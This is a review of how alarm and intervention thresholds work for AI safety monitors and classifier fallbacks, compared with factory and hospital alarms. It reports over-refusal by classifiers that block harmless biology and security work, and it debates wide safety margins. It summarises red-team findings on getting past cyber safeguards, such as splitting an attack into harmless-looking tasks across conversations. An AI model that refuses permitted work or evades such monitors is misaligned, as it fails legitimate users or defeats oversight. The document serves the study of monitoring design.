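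*Bistable by Construction* withdraws its general claim that real coding agents work in the constant-alarm range, because a production system with stronger models acted more slowly and its shorter sessions never drove the score to its maximum. It also no longer treats a correlation between two of the monitors as evidence, since both depended on the error rate. The arithmetic of fading still holds, but the tipping points come from 20 runs of one coding agent on two software projects.

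### People disagree about when to step in

Neither kind of alarm matched human judgement, and people also disagreed with each other. Modgil asked three people to mark where someone should interrupt an agent during a 56-action run in which it eventually fixed a bug without help. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action was flagged by all three. Their agreement was 0.047 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

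The newer alarms fired nine times on this run, and only two of those matched an action that at least two people had flagged. Both came from a rule that fired on a large share of actions anyway. Language-model judges were also unstable. Between two runs with identical settings, the number of times Claude recommended that the agent step back and reconsider rose from 6 to 13.

This is one run with three annotators, so agreement could be quite different elsewhere. Still, their disagreement makes human timing a weak target for tuning thresholds. A better test is to intervene and see whether the outcome improves.

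### The cost of acting on an alarm

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) ran that test on simulated robot arms. They saved the complete state of the simulator and the robot's controller every 8 or 10 steps, then restarted from each saved state many times. Some restarts let the robot continue, and others first ran a short recovery manoeuvre in which the arm paused and pulled back. The study covers 1,562 attempts, 262 of which failed, and 128,340 restarts.

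Their cost measure is the expected cost of completing a task, including failed attempts and retries. Resetting the robot costs 1 unit, and the time for a typical successful attempt costs 0.1. Every failure ran until the time limit, after which the robot needed a reset anyway. Stopping early therefore saves only time, while a false alarm adds a reset and a new attempt. The two balance at

break-even false-alarm rate = (failures ÷ successes) × saving per failure ÷ cost per false alarm

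One monitor raised an alarm when the robot arm had stopped making progress. On the first controller, OpenVLA-OFT, there were 0.159 failures per success. The monitor caught 88% of failures, on average at step 133 of 220, which saved 0.079 units per failure. Each false alarm added 1.24 units. The monitor would break even at a false-alarm rate of 0.159 × 0.079 ÷ 1.24, or about 1.0% per successful attempt, but its actual rate was 7.25%. It added 0.0835 units to each completed task, an increase of about 28%. On the second controller, π0.5, the break-even rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%.

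Even for a detector that flagged every failure at the first step, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate was only 2.0% to 3.3%. A rule that used no sensor and stopped every attempt at step 168 added just 0.004 units, far less than the progress monitor did.

The monitor most like a probe used OpenVLA-OFT's internal activity. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set its threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, but the rate rose to 26.5% on held-out tasks. The monitor added about half a reset per completed task.

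The monitors looked much better on the usual measures of detection than on cost. Five measures of accuracy and timing favoured them in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none of the 15 combinations of monitor and test set had a lower cost than never intervening. These comparisons overlap, so they aren't independent tests. Part of the apparent accuracy came from the length of the attempts. Every failure reached the time limit, so a score that only counted steps separated failures from successes perfectly. On just the early part of each attempt, the progress monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

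### The same alarm with a different response

The value of an alarm also depended on the response it triggered. With the same monitors, using the recovery manoeuvre instead of a full reset cut the added cost by a factor of 3 to 13. Even so, on the two main test sets, no monitor had a clearly lower cost than never intervening.

A recovery manoeuvre that helps one system can hurt another. For OpenVLA-OFT, 14 of 66 failed attempts included a point from which simply continuing would probably have succeeded, and making the recovery manoeuvre available raised that number to 34. On a deliberately weakened version of the controller, the manoeuvre lowered the number from 51 of 87 to 41.

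The exceptions to the poor results were on weakened controllers, where the monitor that read internal activity did better than never intervening in three of six tests. The largest improvement was 0.043 units, in a setting where 34% of attempts failed.

The study covers only simulated robots, whose failures did no damage, and Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose the costs themselves. If each failure caused damage equivalent to one reset, and every correct alarm came in time to prevent it, the same accounting would raise the progress monitor's break-even rate on OpenVLA-OFT from 1% to about 11%. Intervening would then be worthwhile despite the monitor's 7.25% false-alarm rate. The study therefore gives good reason to calculate the value of each intervention, but it doesn't show that safety interventions are usually a waste.

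Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, found a similar problem with language agents doing simulated household tasks. When the estimated chance of failure was above 0.7, handing over to an expert was the best choice 46% of the time and giving up was best 48% of the time, so the score was not enough to choose between them. Recalibrating a score doesn't help, because it changes the numbers without changing their order.

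They therefore trained the monitor to predict how well each intervention would turn out, using tasks they could replay from the same point with each option. On 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 as the fallback, this system handed over in 35% of tasks and succeeded in 45%. A system based on failure risk handed over in 48% and succeeded in 37%. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning problems where the available intervention was weaker or the failure score was already enough. A team that uses fallback in conversations could collect similar evidence by replaying flagged conversations with both models.

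### Corrections triggered by a probe

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models arithmetic problems of two to four steps and planted a wrong result in an earlier step. A linear probe on the models' activations detected the planted errors with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model setups, but it predicted whether the final answer would be wrong no better than chance, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.53.

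When the probe fired, the system applied one of three corrections. It reminded the model to recheck its work, rewrote the previous step, or sampled four continuations and kept the one with the lowest probe score. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for Qwen2.5-3B:

| Planted error | Problems | Reminder | Rewrite previous step | Best of four continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
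| Wrong unit | 16 | 0 | +37.5 | 0 |
| Result off by one | 13 | 0 | −7.7 | +15.4 |
| Result ten times too large | 9 | 0 | +11.1 | +11.1 |
| Wrong operation | 16 | 0 | +6.2 | +6.2 |
| Wrong percentage | 11 | 0 | −18.2 | −9.1 |
| All | 65 | 0 | +7.7 | +4.6 |

Rewriting the previous step corrected 21 wrong answers but made 16 correct ones wrong. Choosing among four continuations corrected four wrong answers and made one correct answer wrong. On Llama 3.1 8B, it corrected four and made none wrong. Chance could explain any of these overall gains, and the results for individual error types rest on even fewer problems. Choosing among continuations made generation take roughly ten times as much computation.

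Rewriting the step lowered the share of problems on which the probe fired from at least 96% to 32–39%, but accuracy didn't improve correspondingly. An exit rule based on this probe would often have treated the problem as solved when the final answer was still wrong.

### How much a cap protects

Goel and colleagues allowed at most three corrections per problem to limit computation. In principle, the reminder needs such a cap because it leaves the wrong number in the text, where the probe can keep detecting it. But the problems had only two to four steps each, so the cap would rarely have made a difference, and the experiment barely tests whether it prevents runaway triggering.

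*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, using a monitor that reads text instead of activations. A small language model predicted whether an agent would fail, with an AUROC of 0.94. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning, up to three times per task.

In one case, an agent immediately identified which star of the television series *Roseanne* was in *Scream 2*. The monitor intervened, so the agent started a search. The search triggered another intervention, and the agent continued until it ran out of steps without giving an answer. In one set of 100 questions, the monitor intervened at least three times on 78 of them for a model other than the worst-affected one. At that rate, interventions normally end because they reach the cap.

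The worst-affected model, MiniMax-M2.1, answered 64% of these questions correctly without the monitor and 35% to 39% with it. The share it left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. The cap prevented an endless loop, but three interventions were enough to cause most of this damage.

Vasudev and colleagues give a condition for when an intervention helps on balance:

p > d / (r + d)

Here p is the share of tasks that fail without the intervention, r is the share of those failures that it rescues, and d is the share of otherwise successful tasks that it spoils. Across two sets of questions, the interventions rescued 12% of MiniMax's failures and spoiled 35% of its successes. They would help only if MiniMax failed more than about 74% of the time, but it failed on 36% of one set and 53% of the other. In a trial with Qwen-3-8B on household tasks, r was 12% and d was 56%, so the required failure rate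 was 82%, and the model failed 89% of the time. In the full test, the best intervention raised its success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

In every question-answering task that the interventions spoiled, the agent would otherwise have succeeded within its first two steps. Vasudev and colleagues recommend intervening later. That is sensible for preventing mistakes, but a safety system can't always wait, because the first action may be dangerous.

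In these experiments, once the agent reached the cap, it continued without further interventions. That is reasonable for trivia, but in a safety system, reaching the cap should lock the intervention on.

### Handing over for a fixed number of steps

*TrigReason* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) needs no exit threshold because it fixes the length of an intervention in advance. A small model does most of the reasoning and a larger one helps. One trigger fires when hesitation words such as "wait" and "hmm" appear in three steps in a row. The larger model then writes the next step, and the small model resumes.

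This trigger fired on only 4.7% of steps, but enabling it raised accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems from 23.3% to 29.6%. Letting the larger model write two or three steps instead of one added little. The trigger reads text rather than activations, but a probe could use the same rule and start a fixed-length handover after three high scores in a row.

A fixed handover ends whether or not the problem has gone away, so it works best when returning control too early does little harm and the monitor can soon start another handover. It can also trigger another handover itself, because the published algorithm includes the larger model's step when it checks the last three steps for hesitation. If the larger model also writes "wait", a single hesitant step from the small model is enough to cause another handover. Clearing the count after each handover would prevent this, but the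 monitor would then have to wait for three new hesitant steps.

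## Deployed language models that change model or add checks when flagged

In TrigReason, the larger model takes over for a single reasoning step. When commercial chatbots change model or add checks, the change lasts for an hour, for days, or until the user reverses it. Most of the published detail concerns Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 as its most capable public model, and Fable 5.1, released in September. Anthropic also offers these models to vetted customers, with some safeguards lifted, as Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. When a safety classifier flags a request to Fable, a weaker model from Anthropic's Opus series usually answers it.

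### How a Claude conversation gets back to the original model

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, one flagged request in the Claude apps switches the rest of the conversation to an Opus model unless the user picks Fable again. The app re-runs the blocked request on Opus, shows a notice and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 follow the same rule and, Anthropic says, fall back to older Opus models. Users can also turn automatic switching off, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation until they edit the request or send it to a weaker model.

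This latch prevents flicker because only the user can undo the switch, but nobody checks that the danger has passed before the user returns to Fable. After that, protection depends on the classifiers, which check every request along with everything else the model reads. Fable may therefore fall back again at once if the original request is still in the conversation, and Anthropic suggests editing the message before retrying. Editing won't help if the cause was a file, a search result or something in the app's memory, and a trigger in memory could presumably cause fallbacks in new conversations too.

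Developers who use Claude through its API get a refusal by default and have to turn fallback on. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the API then records which model answered the flagged request and, for about an hour, sends later requests in that conversation straight to that model without running Fable. This exit is only loosely timed, since Anthropic warns that the API may try Fable again at any time.

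Suppose an agent sends one request a minute for eight hours after its first fallback, and the flagged text stays in its history and would trigger the classifier every time. If the API kept no record of the fallback, Fable would refuse all 480 requests before Opus answered them. If the record lasted an hour, Fable would refuse about eight. Each hourly attempt would be much like a trial return after a fixed wait.

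The API identifies the conversation by a hash, a short code computed from the text so far. Editing an earlier message changes the hash, so the next request should go to Fable again. A developer can therefore end the fallback early by removing the text that triggered it.

None of these exits depends on a score falling. That would be difficult in practice because Fable isn't processing the conversation while Opus is answering, so there are no Fable activations for a probe to measure. To use an exit threshold, the system would have to run Fable alongside Opus just to produce a score.

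In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain that when several agents share a job, only the agent that received the refusal moves to Opus, and the others stay on Fable. One false alarm doesn't slow down the whole team, but an agent still on Fable could carry on with the same dangerous project if its own share of the work looks harmless. Bricken and colleagues also warn that resubmitting a refused request to the same model produces another refusal. They advise developers who write their own retry code to keep the conversation on the fallback model until it ends, which makes the fallback a latch. Anthropic's ready-made retry software does the same as long as the developer reuses its saved state.

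A classifier can also interrupt Fable partway through an answer. If the answer is streaming to the user, Opus continues from the partial answer, but it receives only the text, not Fable's reasoning. If the developer asked for the answer in one piece, the API discards what Fable wrote and Opus answers from the beginning.

### OpenAI's temporary checks

OpenAI applies some safety checks to a whole account instead of one conversation. A single risky request or response triggers a check on that exchange. Many recent cybersecurity or biology requests that look risky can trigger checks on every request the account sends to GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra, whatever the subject. OpenAI designed the account-level checks to cover ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, so activity in one can slow down the other. The model stays the same unless the user chooses to retry with Luna, a faster and weaker model that doesn't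 use these checks.

The account-level checks end once recent activity no longer meets OpenAI's criteria and a temporary period has run out. This is roughly equivalent to combining an exit threshold with a hold time for a probe. New risky activity extends the period, and OpenAI gives no fixed length for it.

A renewable timer can last much longer than its nominal length for someone whose ordinary work looks suspicious. Suppose that a security researcher sets off flags at random, and that each flag keeps the checks on for the next seven days. The seven days are invented, and OpenAI's real trigger depends on volume, but the arithmetic shows the general effect. If flags arrive at an average rate λ and the period is T, then

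share of time under checks = 1 − e^(−λT)

mean length of an episode = (e^(λT) − 1) / λ

| Flags per week | Time under checks, renewable timer | Mean episode, renewable timer | Time under checks, if flags can't extend the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 12 days | 50% |
| 3 | 95% | 45 days | 75% |

This is a kind of runaway triggering in which the user's work, rather than the intervention, keeps the alarm on. People often retry when something fails, so the intervention could still contribute if OpenAI counts retries of a blocked request as new activity.

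Account-level memory covers a gap left by Claude's latch, which has no effect beyond a single conversation. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking the model's cyber safeguards. In one session, they had the model write parts of an attack as separate, harmless-looking tasks in new conversations, and a second, weaker model supplied the part that aimed the attack at the target. Counting suspicious requests across the account might reveal this pattern, but only if some of the requests looked suspicious individually.

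OpenAI also has a harsher measure for developers, described in its *Cybersecurity checks*. If suspicious activity exceeds set thresholds, an organisation can lose access to the most cyber-capable models for seven days, or less if it appeals successfully. If the organisation gives each end user an identifier, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, one end user's behaviour could cause all the others to lose access.

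OpenAI has said it is still calibrating these systems. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) warned that the "automated classifier-based monitors" on GPT-5.3-Codex might affect people doing legitimate security work while the company adjusted the monitors. The documentation for the later GPT-6 Cyber carries nearly the same warning.

| System | Kind of exit | Effect on flicker | Effect on runaway triggering |
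|---|---|---|---|
| Claude apps | Latch that the user resets | Prevents it unless the user keeps switching back | Flagged text can trigger a new fallback after each return |
| Claude API | Timed exit, about an hour | Limits it to roughly one switch back an hour | The loop continues, but slowly |
| Claude retry software | Latch, while the developer reuses the saved state | Prevents it | No loop while the latch holds |
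| OpenAI account checks | Renewable timer | Limits it by the length of the period | New flagged activity prolongs the checks |
| OpenAI API suspension | Timed exit of seven days, or an appeal | Prevents it for the period | Blocked requests can't add new model output |

### Which of these systems read activations

The clearest documentation covers Claude's cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes a probe that reads the model's activations and screens all traffic. A second classifier checks what the probe flags, as in the system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fable 5.1 works the same way. The Fable 5 card's description of the safeguard gives no threshold, smoothing window or false-positive rate for the probe.

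The probe is specific to one model. Anthropic ran a public contest with rewards for breaking a similar set of safeguards on Opus 4.8. For those safeguards, it reused the second-stage classifier but trained a new probe on Opus 4.8's activations, using the same data.

There is less evidence that the biology safeguards read a model's internal state. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the classifiers as smaller automated AI systems, trained from written rules about what to allow, and doesn't mention activations. OpenAI's pages refer only to automated safety systems and classifiers. These systems may or may not use probes, so their false-alarm figures are evidence about switching models in general and not about reading a model's internal state.

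The Fable 5 tests also show that a flag can come late in a long task. When Anthropic had the model work on exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. The model's work from those turns could remain in the conversation for the fallback model to build on.

Anthropic also reads activations when it reviews a model's past behaviour. Fable 5.1's system card describes a natural language autoencoder, which describes the activations at a single token in words. Anthropic used it to examine transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had already flagged. A wrong description wastes some of a reviewer's time, whereas a miss by the cyber probe can let an attack through.

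### What a switch costs

Each model keeps its own cache of the conversation, so a new model has to build one from scratch. Bricken and colleagues report that, at normal prices, writing a token to the cache costs 1.25 times as much as an ordinary input token if the cache lasts five minutes and twice as much if it lasts an hour, while reading a token from it costs a tenth as much. In a conversation of 100,000 tokens, the next request therefore costs the same as 10,000 ordinary input tokens if the same model continues, and the same as 125,000 or 200,000 if another model takes over.

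Anthropic refunds the difference when a classifier causes the switch, so the fallback request costs the same as if the conversation had been on Opus all along. Under the current terms in Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, the refusal comes with a token that the developer must use within five minutes, although the API's built-in fallback handles this automatically. No credit is available for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model.

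The credit doesn't cover switching back to Fable 5, because it comes with a refusal and applies only to the permitted fallback models. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, switching back with a 100,000-token conversation costs $0.10 if its cache is still live, and $1.25 or $2.00 if the cache has expired. Under the cost rule for switching, the gap between starting and stopping should be wider when switches are expensive. Here the switch back is the expensive one, so returning too early and falling back again would waste the user's money as well as their time.

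Anthropic has also started to charge for some refusals. In June 2026, a request was free if the classifier blocked it before the model had written anything. Anthropic now charges for such a request if it concerns biology or the development of frontier language models, or if it tries to extract the model's reasoning. It says that this disrupts large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards, and that it chose categories in which it measured few false positives as of September. An attacker who sends thousands of variations to find the edge of the classifier now pays for each one, but a biologist whose harmless request is blocked by mistake also pays for the refusal, and pays again for the fallback answer.

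Lost quality is harder to price. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks carried out on the command line, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 for the rest of the task in 20.9% of attempts:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5, with no such fallback | 88.0% |
| Fable 5, with fallback | 84.3% |
| Opus 4.8 alone | 82.7% |

Opus 4.8 scored 5.3 points lower than Mythos 5. If falling back to Opus had lowered the score by 5.3 points on each affected attempt, Fable's average would have dropped by about 1.1 points, but it dropped by 3.7. Perhaps the flagged tasks were particularly hard for Opus, or perhaps taking over halfway through causes additional mistakes. The larger drop could also be due to chance, since the difference between Fable and Mythos has a standard error of about 2.3 points if each score comes from 445 attempts.

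The fallback model is also less safe in some respects. Anthropic ran its standard behavioural tests on Fable 5.1 with fallback switched on, in about 720 simulated investigations, and found slightly worse behaviour on several measures, because the older models are less well aligned. An agent that falls back because of a cyber flag may therefore be a little more likely to misbehave in some unrelated way. Opus serves as the backup because it is less capable of giving dangerous help in cybersecurity or biology, whereas the backup controller in the Simplex architecture is the component that engineers can verify.

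### How often the safeguards trigger

When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. The remaining sessions include some that the classifiers were right to flag, so their share isn't a false-positive rate. It also isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' system would have refused, which is a share of requests. If a session had 20 requests with independent chances of a flag, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests, roughly five times the rate for Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' system. This comparison is crude, but a higher rate would be unsurprising because Fable's classifiers are deliberately much broader in scope.

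An average over all sessions also doesn't show which users get the most fallbacks. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked, and its help page tells users to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity. Fallbacks might occur in almost every session for a toxicologist and never for a novelist. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent users to Opus 4.8.

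In August 2026, Anthropic updated the biology classifier and reported that fallbacks in its tests fell by about 85%. Most of the benefit went to everyday questions, such as how to interpret a lab result, and to clinical work. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. It checked that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research, but didn't publish its miss rate. Raising the threshold would also reduce fallbacks, so the drop is good evidence of a better classifier only if misses stayed about the same.

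Cybersecurity interventions per session fell by about 60% with Fable 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Kelly's *Claude Fable 5.1* specifies that these were sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* calls the drop a 60% reduction in false positives, but also quotes Anthropic's explanation that part of it came from a policy change. Users may now ask Fable to look for vulnerabilities in source code, though not to write exploits for them. Flagging requests to look for vulnerabilities was correct under the old rules, so part of the drop does not reflect better accuracy.

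In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 also blocked significantly less purely defensive coding work than Fable 5 did. This is better evidence of fewer false alarms, though Fable 5.1 still blocked more of this work than Opus 5 did.

### How wide the safety margin should be

Anthropic says its biology classifier has a safety margin, meaning that it blocks some requests that are very likely harmless. Its main argument for this is that harmful and beneficial biology can look the same. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. A sophisticated attacker can disguise a weapons project as such work.

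The cost rule leads to a similar conclusion when the possible harm is large enough. If a miss is a million times as bad as a needless fallback, the system should intervene whenever the chance of danger is above about one in a million, and many ordinary biology questions might exceed that level. A margin also leaves room for error when attackers reword their requests. The UK's AI Security Institute took a few hours to find a way round Fable 5's cyber safeguards that worked for single questions. With about two more days, it sometimes got the model through several steps of a malicious task. If rewording lowers a dangerous request's score from 0.80 to 0.65, an entry threshold of 0.60 still catches it, but one of 0.70 does not.

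Anthropic also argues that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone, including the large majority who never ask about biology. For Fable 5.1, it again chose what it calls a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model was more capable.

The case against a wide margin is that it takes the best model away from people whose work is mostly beneficial, such as doctors, biologists and security staff who defend against attacks. It can also drive them to other models. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. If users with harmful aims can switch just as easily to an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, a wide margin prevents less harm than the cost rule assumes.

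The 85% cut partly supports both the users and Anthropic. It came only two months after launch, so more work on the classifier could probably have avoided most of the original biology fallbacks, as users had complained. The cut also fits Anthropic's account of the margin as a temporary measure that allowed an earlier release. Without published miss rates from before and after the cut, outsiders can't tell whether the remaining margin is too wide or too narrow.

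A provider can narrow the margin for some users without narrowing it for everyone. Anthropic now runs verification programmes that give vetted security and life-science organisations access with fewer restrictions, and it says it also considers trust signals from users' accounts. Under the cost rule, a question from a verified hospital justifies a higher entry threshold than the same question from an unverified user, because the hospital is less likely to be dangerous before it asks anything.

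### The dispute over Fable 5's undisclosed safeguard

Fable 5 launched on June 9, 2026 with a safeguard that took effect without notifying the user, unlike every Claude intervention described so far. The next day, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quoted the original system card, which said Anthropic had added measures to "limit Claude's effectiveness for requests targeting frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large models. These requests didn't fall back to Opus. OODA Loop reported that the safeguard used prompt modification, steering vectors or PEFT, which retrains a model by adjusting only a small number of weights. That makes it the closest commercial counterpart to the steering experiments, although the list doesn't show which method was used on any given request.

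Anthropic's reason was that recent models can speed up AI development, including at companies whose safeguards might not match the risks. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models. Anthropic argued that without technical enforcement, this ban would mainly restrain those who obey it and so help "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

The objection was mostly to the secrecy. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted that Anthropic had the right to use visible cyber and biology filters and was consistent in using them, even though they frustrated users. It called the safeguard on model development the damaging part of the story.

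A hidden intervention also removes the usual ways to correct a false alarm. Users who see a fallback notice can edit the request, switch back, report a mistake or take the work to another model. Without a notice, they may take a weakened answer as evidence that their idea doesn't work. According to Anthropic's current documentation, harmless machine-learning work can trigger this category, so some researchers would probably have received weakened answers without knowing it.

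The safeguard affected few users, but it could have altered a large share of their requests. According to jc-aiwiki, a wiki that summarises the original system card, Anthropic estimated that about 0.03% of traffic was affected, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If nearly all of that traffic came from those organisations and they sent an average amount, the safeguard would have altered about 30% of their requests. The share would have been smaller if they sent more than average.

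Keeping an intervention secret makes it harder for attackers to learn how far they can go without triggering it. Anthropic tests its cyber safeguards with an automated attacker that gets up to 400 calls to the model, sees each time the safeguards block it, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. Attackers who don't know they have triggered an intervention can't search for its limits this way, at least until they compare the answers with those of an unaltered model.

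By June 11, Anthropic had replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback to Opus and revised the system card. The revised card disclosed that early prototypes that modified the model's capabilities as it ran had caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress. Anthropic then used probes to track those signs of distress, and the launched version didn't increase them compared with the unmodified model. Anthropic reported no equivalent figures for how much the modification weakened answers to harmless requests, which a developer would need before choosing steering over fallback.

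## Records from industrial alarms, hospital monitors and internet routing

The safeguards on commercial chatbots are only a few years old. Factories, hospitals and internet providers have spent decades choosing thresholds, gaps and delays for automatic systems, and some have measured the results. Their signals differ from a probe's score, and those differences determine which lessons carry over.

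### Deadbands and delay timers in factories

A large refinery can have thousands of alarms, each of which compares a measurement with a limit. Engineers set them with guidance from ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, and EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users. ISA-18.2 describes a chattering alarm as one that repeatedly moves between its alarm and normal states in a short time. A common test for chattering is whether the same alarm goes off three or more times in a minute.

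The usual remedies are a deadband, which is the engineers' name for a gap, and a delay timer, which requires the measurement to stay past the limit for a set time. The starting values commonly quoted from this guidance depend on the type of measurement:

| Measurement | Deadband, as a share of the operating range | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Flow | 5% | 15 seconds |
| Liquid level | 5% | 60 seconds |
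| Pressure | 2% | 15 seconds |
| Temperature | 1% | 60 seconds |

The deadbands in the table depend on how noisy the signal is, so a choppy flow reading gets 5% and a smooth temperature reading gets 1%. The delays depend on how quickly the signal can change. An alarm on a tank that takes an hour to fill can safely be delayed by a minute, but that may be too long for a pipe under rising pressure. A probe's score is noisy and can change quickly, which suggests a wide deadband and a short delay.

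Iman Izadi, Tongwen Chen, Naseeb Adnan and colleagues at the University of Alberta have worked out how each remedy affects false alarms, missed alarms and detection delay. The same kind of calculation works for a simple example. Suppose that readings are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0, and that a fault raises the average to 3. The alarm limit is 2:

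| Rule | Readings between false alarms | Readings needed to detect the fault | Share of the fault with the alarm off | Restarts per 1,000 readings during the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On above 2, off below 2 | 45 | 1.2 | 16% | 134 |
| Deadband: on above 2, off below 1 | 45 | 1.2 | 2.6% | 22 |
| On after three readings above 2, off at once below 2 | 87,000 | 4.3 | 40% | 95 |
| On after three above 2, off after three below 2 | 87,000 | 4.3 | 1.4% | 3 |

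The deadband barely reduces false alarms, because a single high reading still starts one. During a real fault, it stops the alarm from turning off and restarting. The delay makes false alarms about 2,000 times rarer, but detecting the fault takes three more readings. If the delay applies only to turning the alarm on, the alarm is also off for 40% of the fault, because after every low reading it needs three high ones to restart. Delaying the shutoff as well fixes this. The delay would reduce a probe's false alarms by less, because a probe's high scores tend to come in runs.

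Factory engineers also know things about their systems that designers of model monitors don't. If the pumps can raise a tank's level by at most 1% a minute, the level can rise by at most 1% during a 60-second delay. A probe's score can go from 0.10 to 0.90 in one token, so a delay limits how much text the model writes before the intervention starts, but not how dangerous that text is. Engineers can also measure a sensor's noise while the plant runs steadily, whereas a probe's noise changes with the subject of the conversation. And a factory alarm calls a trained operator, who can look at other instruments and decide that the sensor is faulty, whereas steering acts on the score directly, without anyone checking it first.

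### Hospital alarms that nobody acts on

Görges (2011), in *Signal processing, human factors, and modelling to support bedside care*, reprints a study that he and two colleagues published in 2009. An observer spent 200 hours in the rooms of patients on ventilators in an intensive care unit in Utah and recorded 1,214 alarms, about six an hour. The study sorted them by how staff responded:

- 23% were effective, meaning that a qualified member of staff did something about the alarm within five minutes of its end.
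- 36% were ineffective, because nobody qualified was in the room or came in response.
- 41% were ignored, because someone qualified was there and took no action, or silenced the alarm from the nursing station.

These categories describe how people responded to an alarm, not whether there was danger. An alarm that nobody answered may have been correct. For example, a nurse may ignore an alarm about a problem she already knows about. Similarly, if a log shows that a user overrode an AI intervention, the intervention may still have been correct.

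The median alarm lasted 17 seconds, and about a third ended with no staff in the room. Görges and his colleagues calculated that a 14-second delay would have removed 51% of the ineffective and ignored alarms, and a 19-second delay 67%. The extra five seconds made a difference because many of these alarms lasted between 14 and 19 seconds. A team with a probe could choose a delay in the same way, by logging how many tokens the score stays above the threshold in harmless text and finding the length by which most of these runs have ended.

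The calculation used recorded alarms, so it doesn't show how staff would behave with the delay in place. A delay also removes some short alarms that staff would have acted on. In 77 cases, staff dealt with the cause before the alarm ended.

Suctioning a patient's airway, washing, repositioning and mouth care set off 152 of the ineffective or ignored ventilator alarms. Detecting these activities automatically, together with the 19-second delay, would have cut the total from 934 to 274. A second-stage classifier can similarly recognize harmless contexts that trigger a language model's interventions. However, users can fake such a context, for example by pretending to write a novel, which is much less of a concern with patients.

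### Why one delay doesn't suit every signal

Staff acted on 5% of alarms from pulse oximeters, clips that measure blood oxygen through the skin, but on 83% of alarms from infusion pumps. The alarm on a pump that has stopped delivering a drug also continues until someone attends to it. A delay would therefore postpone the pump alarms without removing any.

In *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU*, a commentary on the study, Pierson (2009) wrote that the delay might be safe if alarms for events such as asystole, when the heart stops beating, and apnea, when breathing stops, still sounded immediately. Waiting 19 seconds does no harm if the patient has moved a hand and disturbed the oximeter, but it postpones resuscitation if the patient's heart has stopped. A designer can judge how useful a delay would be from how noisy the signal is, but whether the delay is safe depends on how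 much harm can happen before it ends.

At 50 tokens a second, a model would write 950 tokens during a 19-second delay, enough for a complete set of dangerous instructions. That delay could be acceptable for a monitor that watches for a gradual drift in tone, but not for one that watches for an agent about to delete a database. Unlike hospitals, however, software can hold back the text or the agent's next action until the delay has passed, which makes the user wait but doesn't reduce safety.

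In *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit*, Lansdowne, Strauss and Scully (2016) tested many combinations of alarm threshold and delay on 44,900 hours of oxygen readings from 962 patient records. Lowering the threshold from 90% to 88% and lengthening the delay from 15 to 25 seconds cut alarms by 62%. At the original settings, 71% of alarms came from drops that recovered within a minute. With a threshold of 84% and a delay of 45 seconds, that share fell to 8.5%, so the remaining alarms were more likely to matter. Lansdowne and colleagues warn that looser settings bring diminishing returns and could slow the response to a real emergency.

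The simulated alarm had no deadband, so it reset as soon as the reading rose above the threshold. In one patient whose oxygen was slowly falling, each threshold produced a burst of alarms when the average reading came near it. Lowering the threshold only delayed the burst. This kind of flicker in real data can be handled with a deadband but not with a new threshold.

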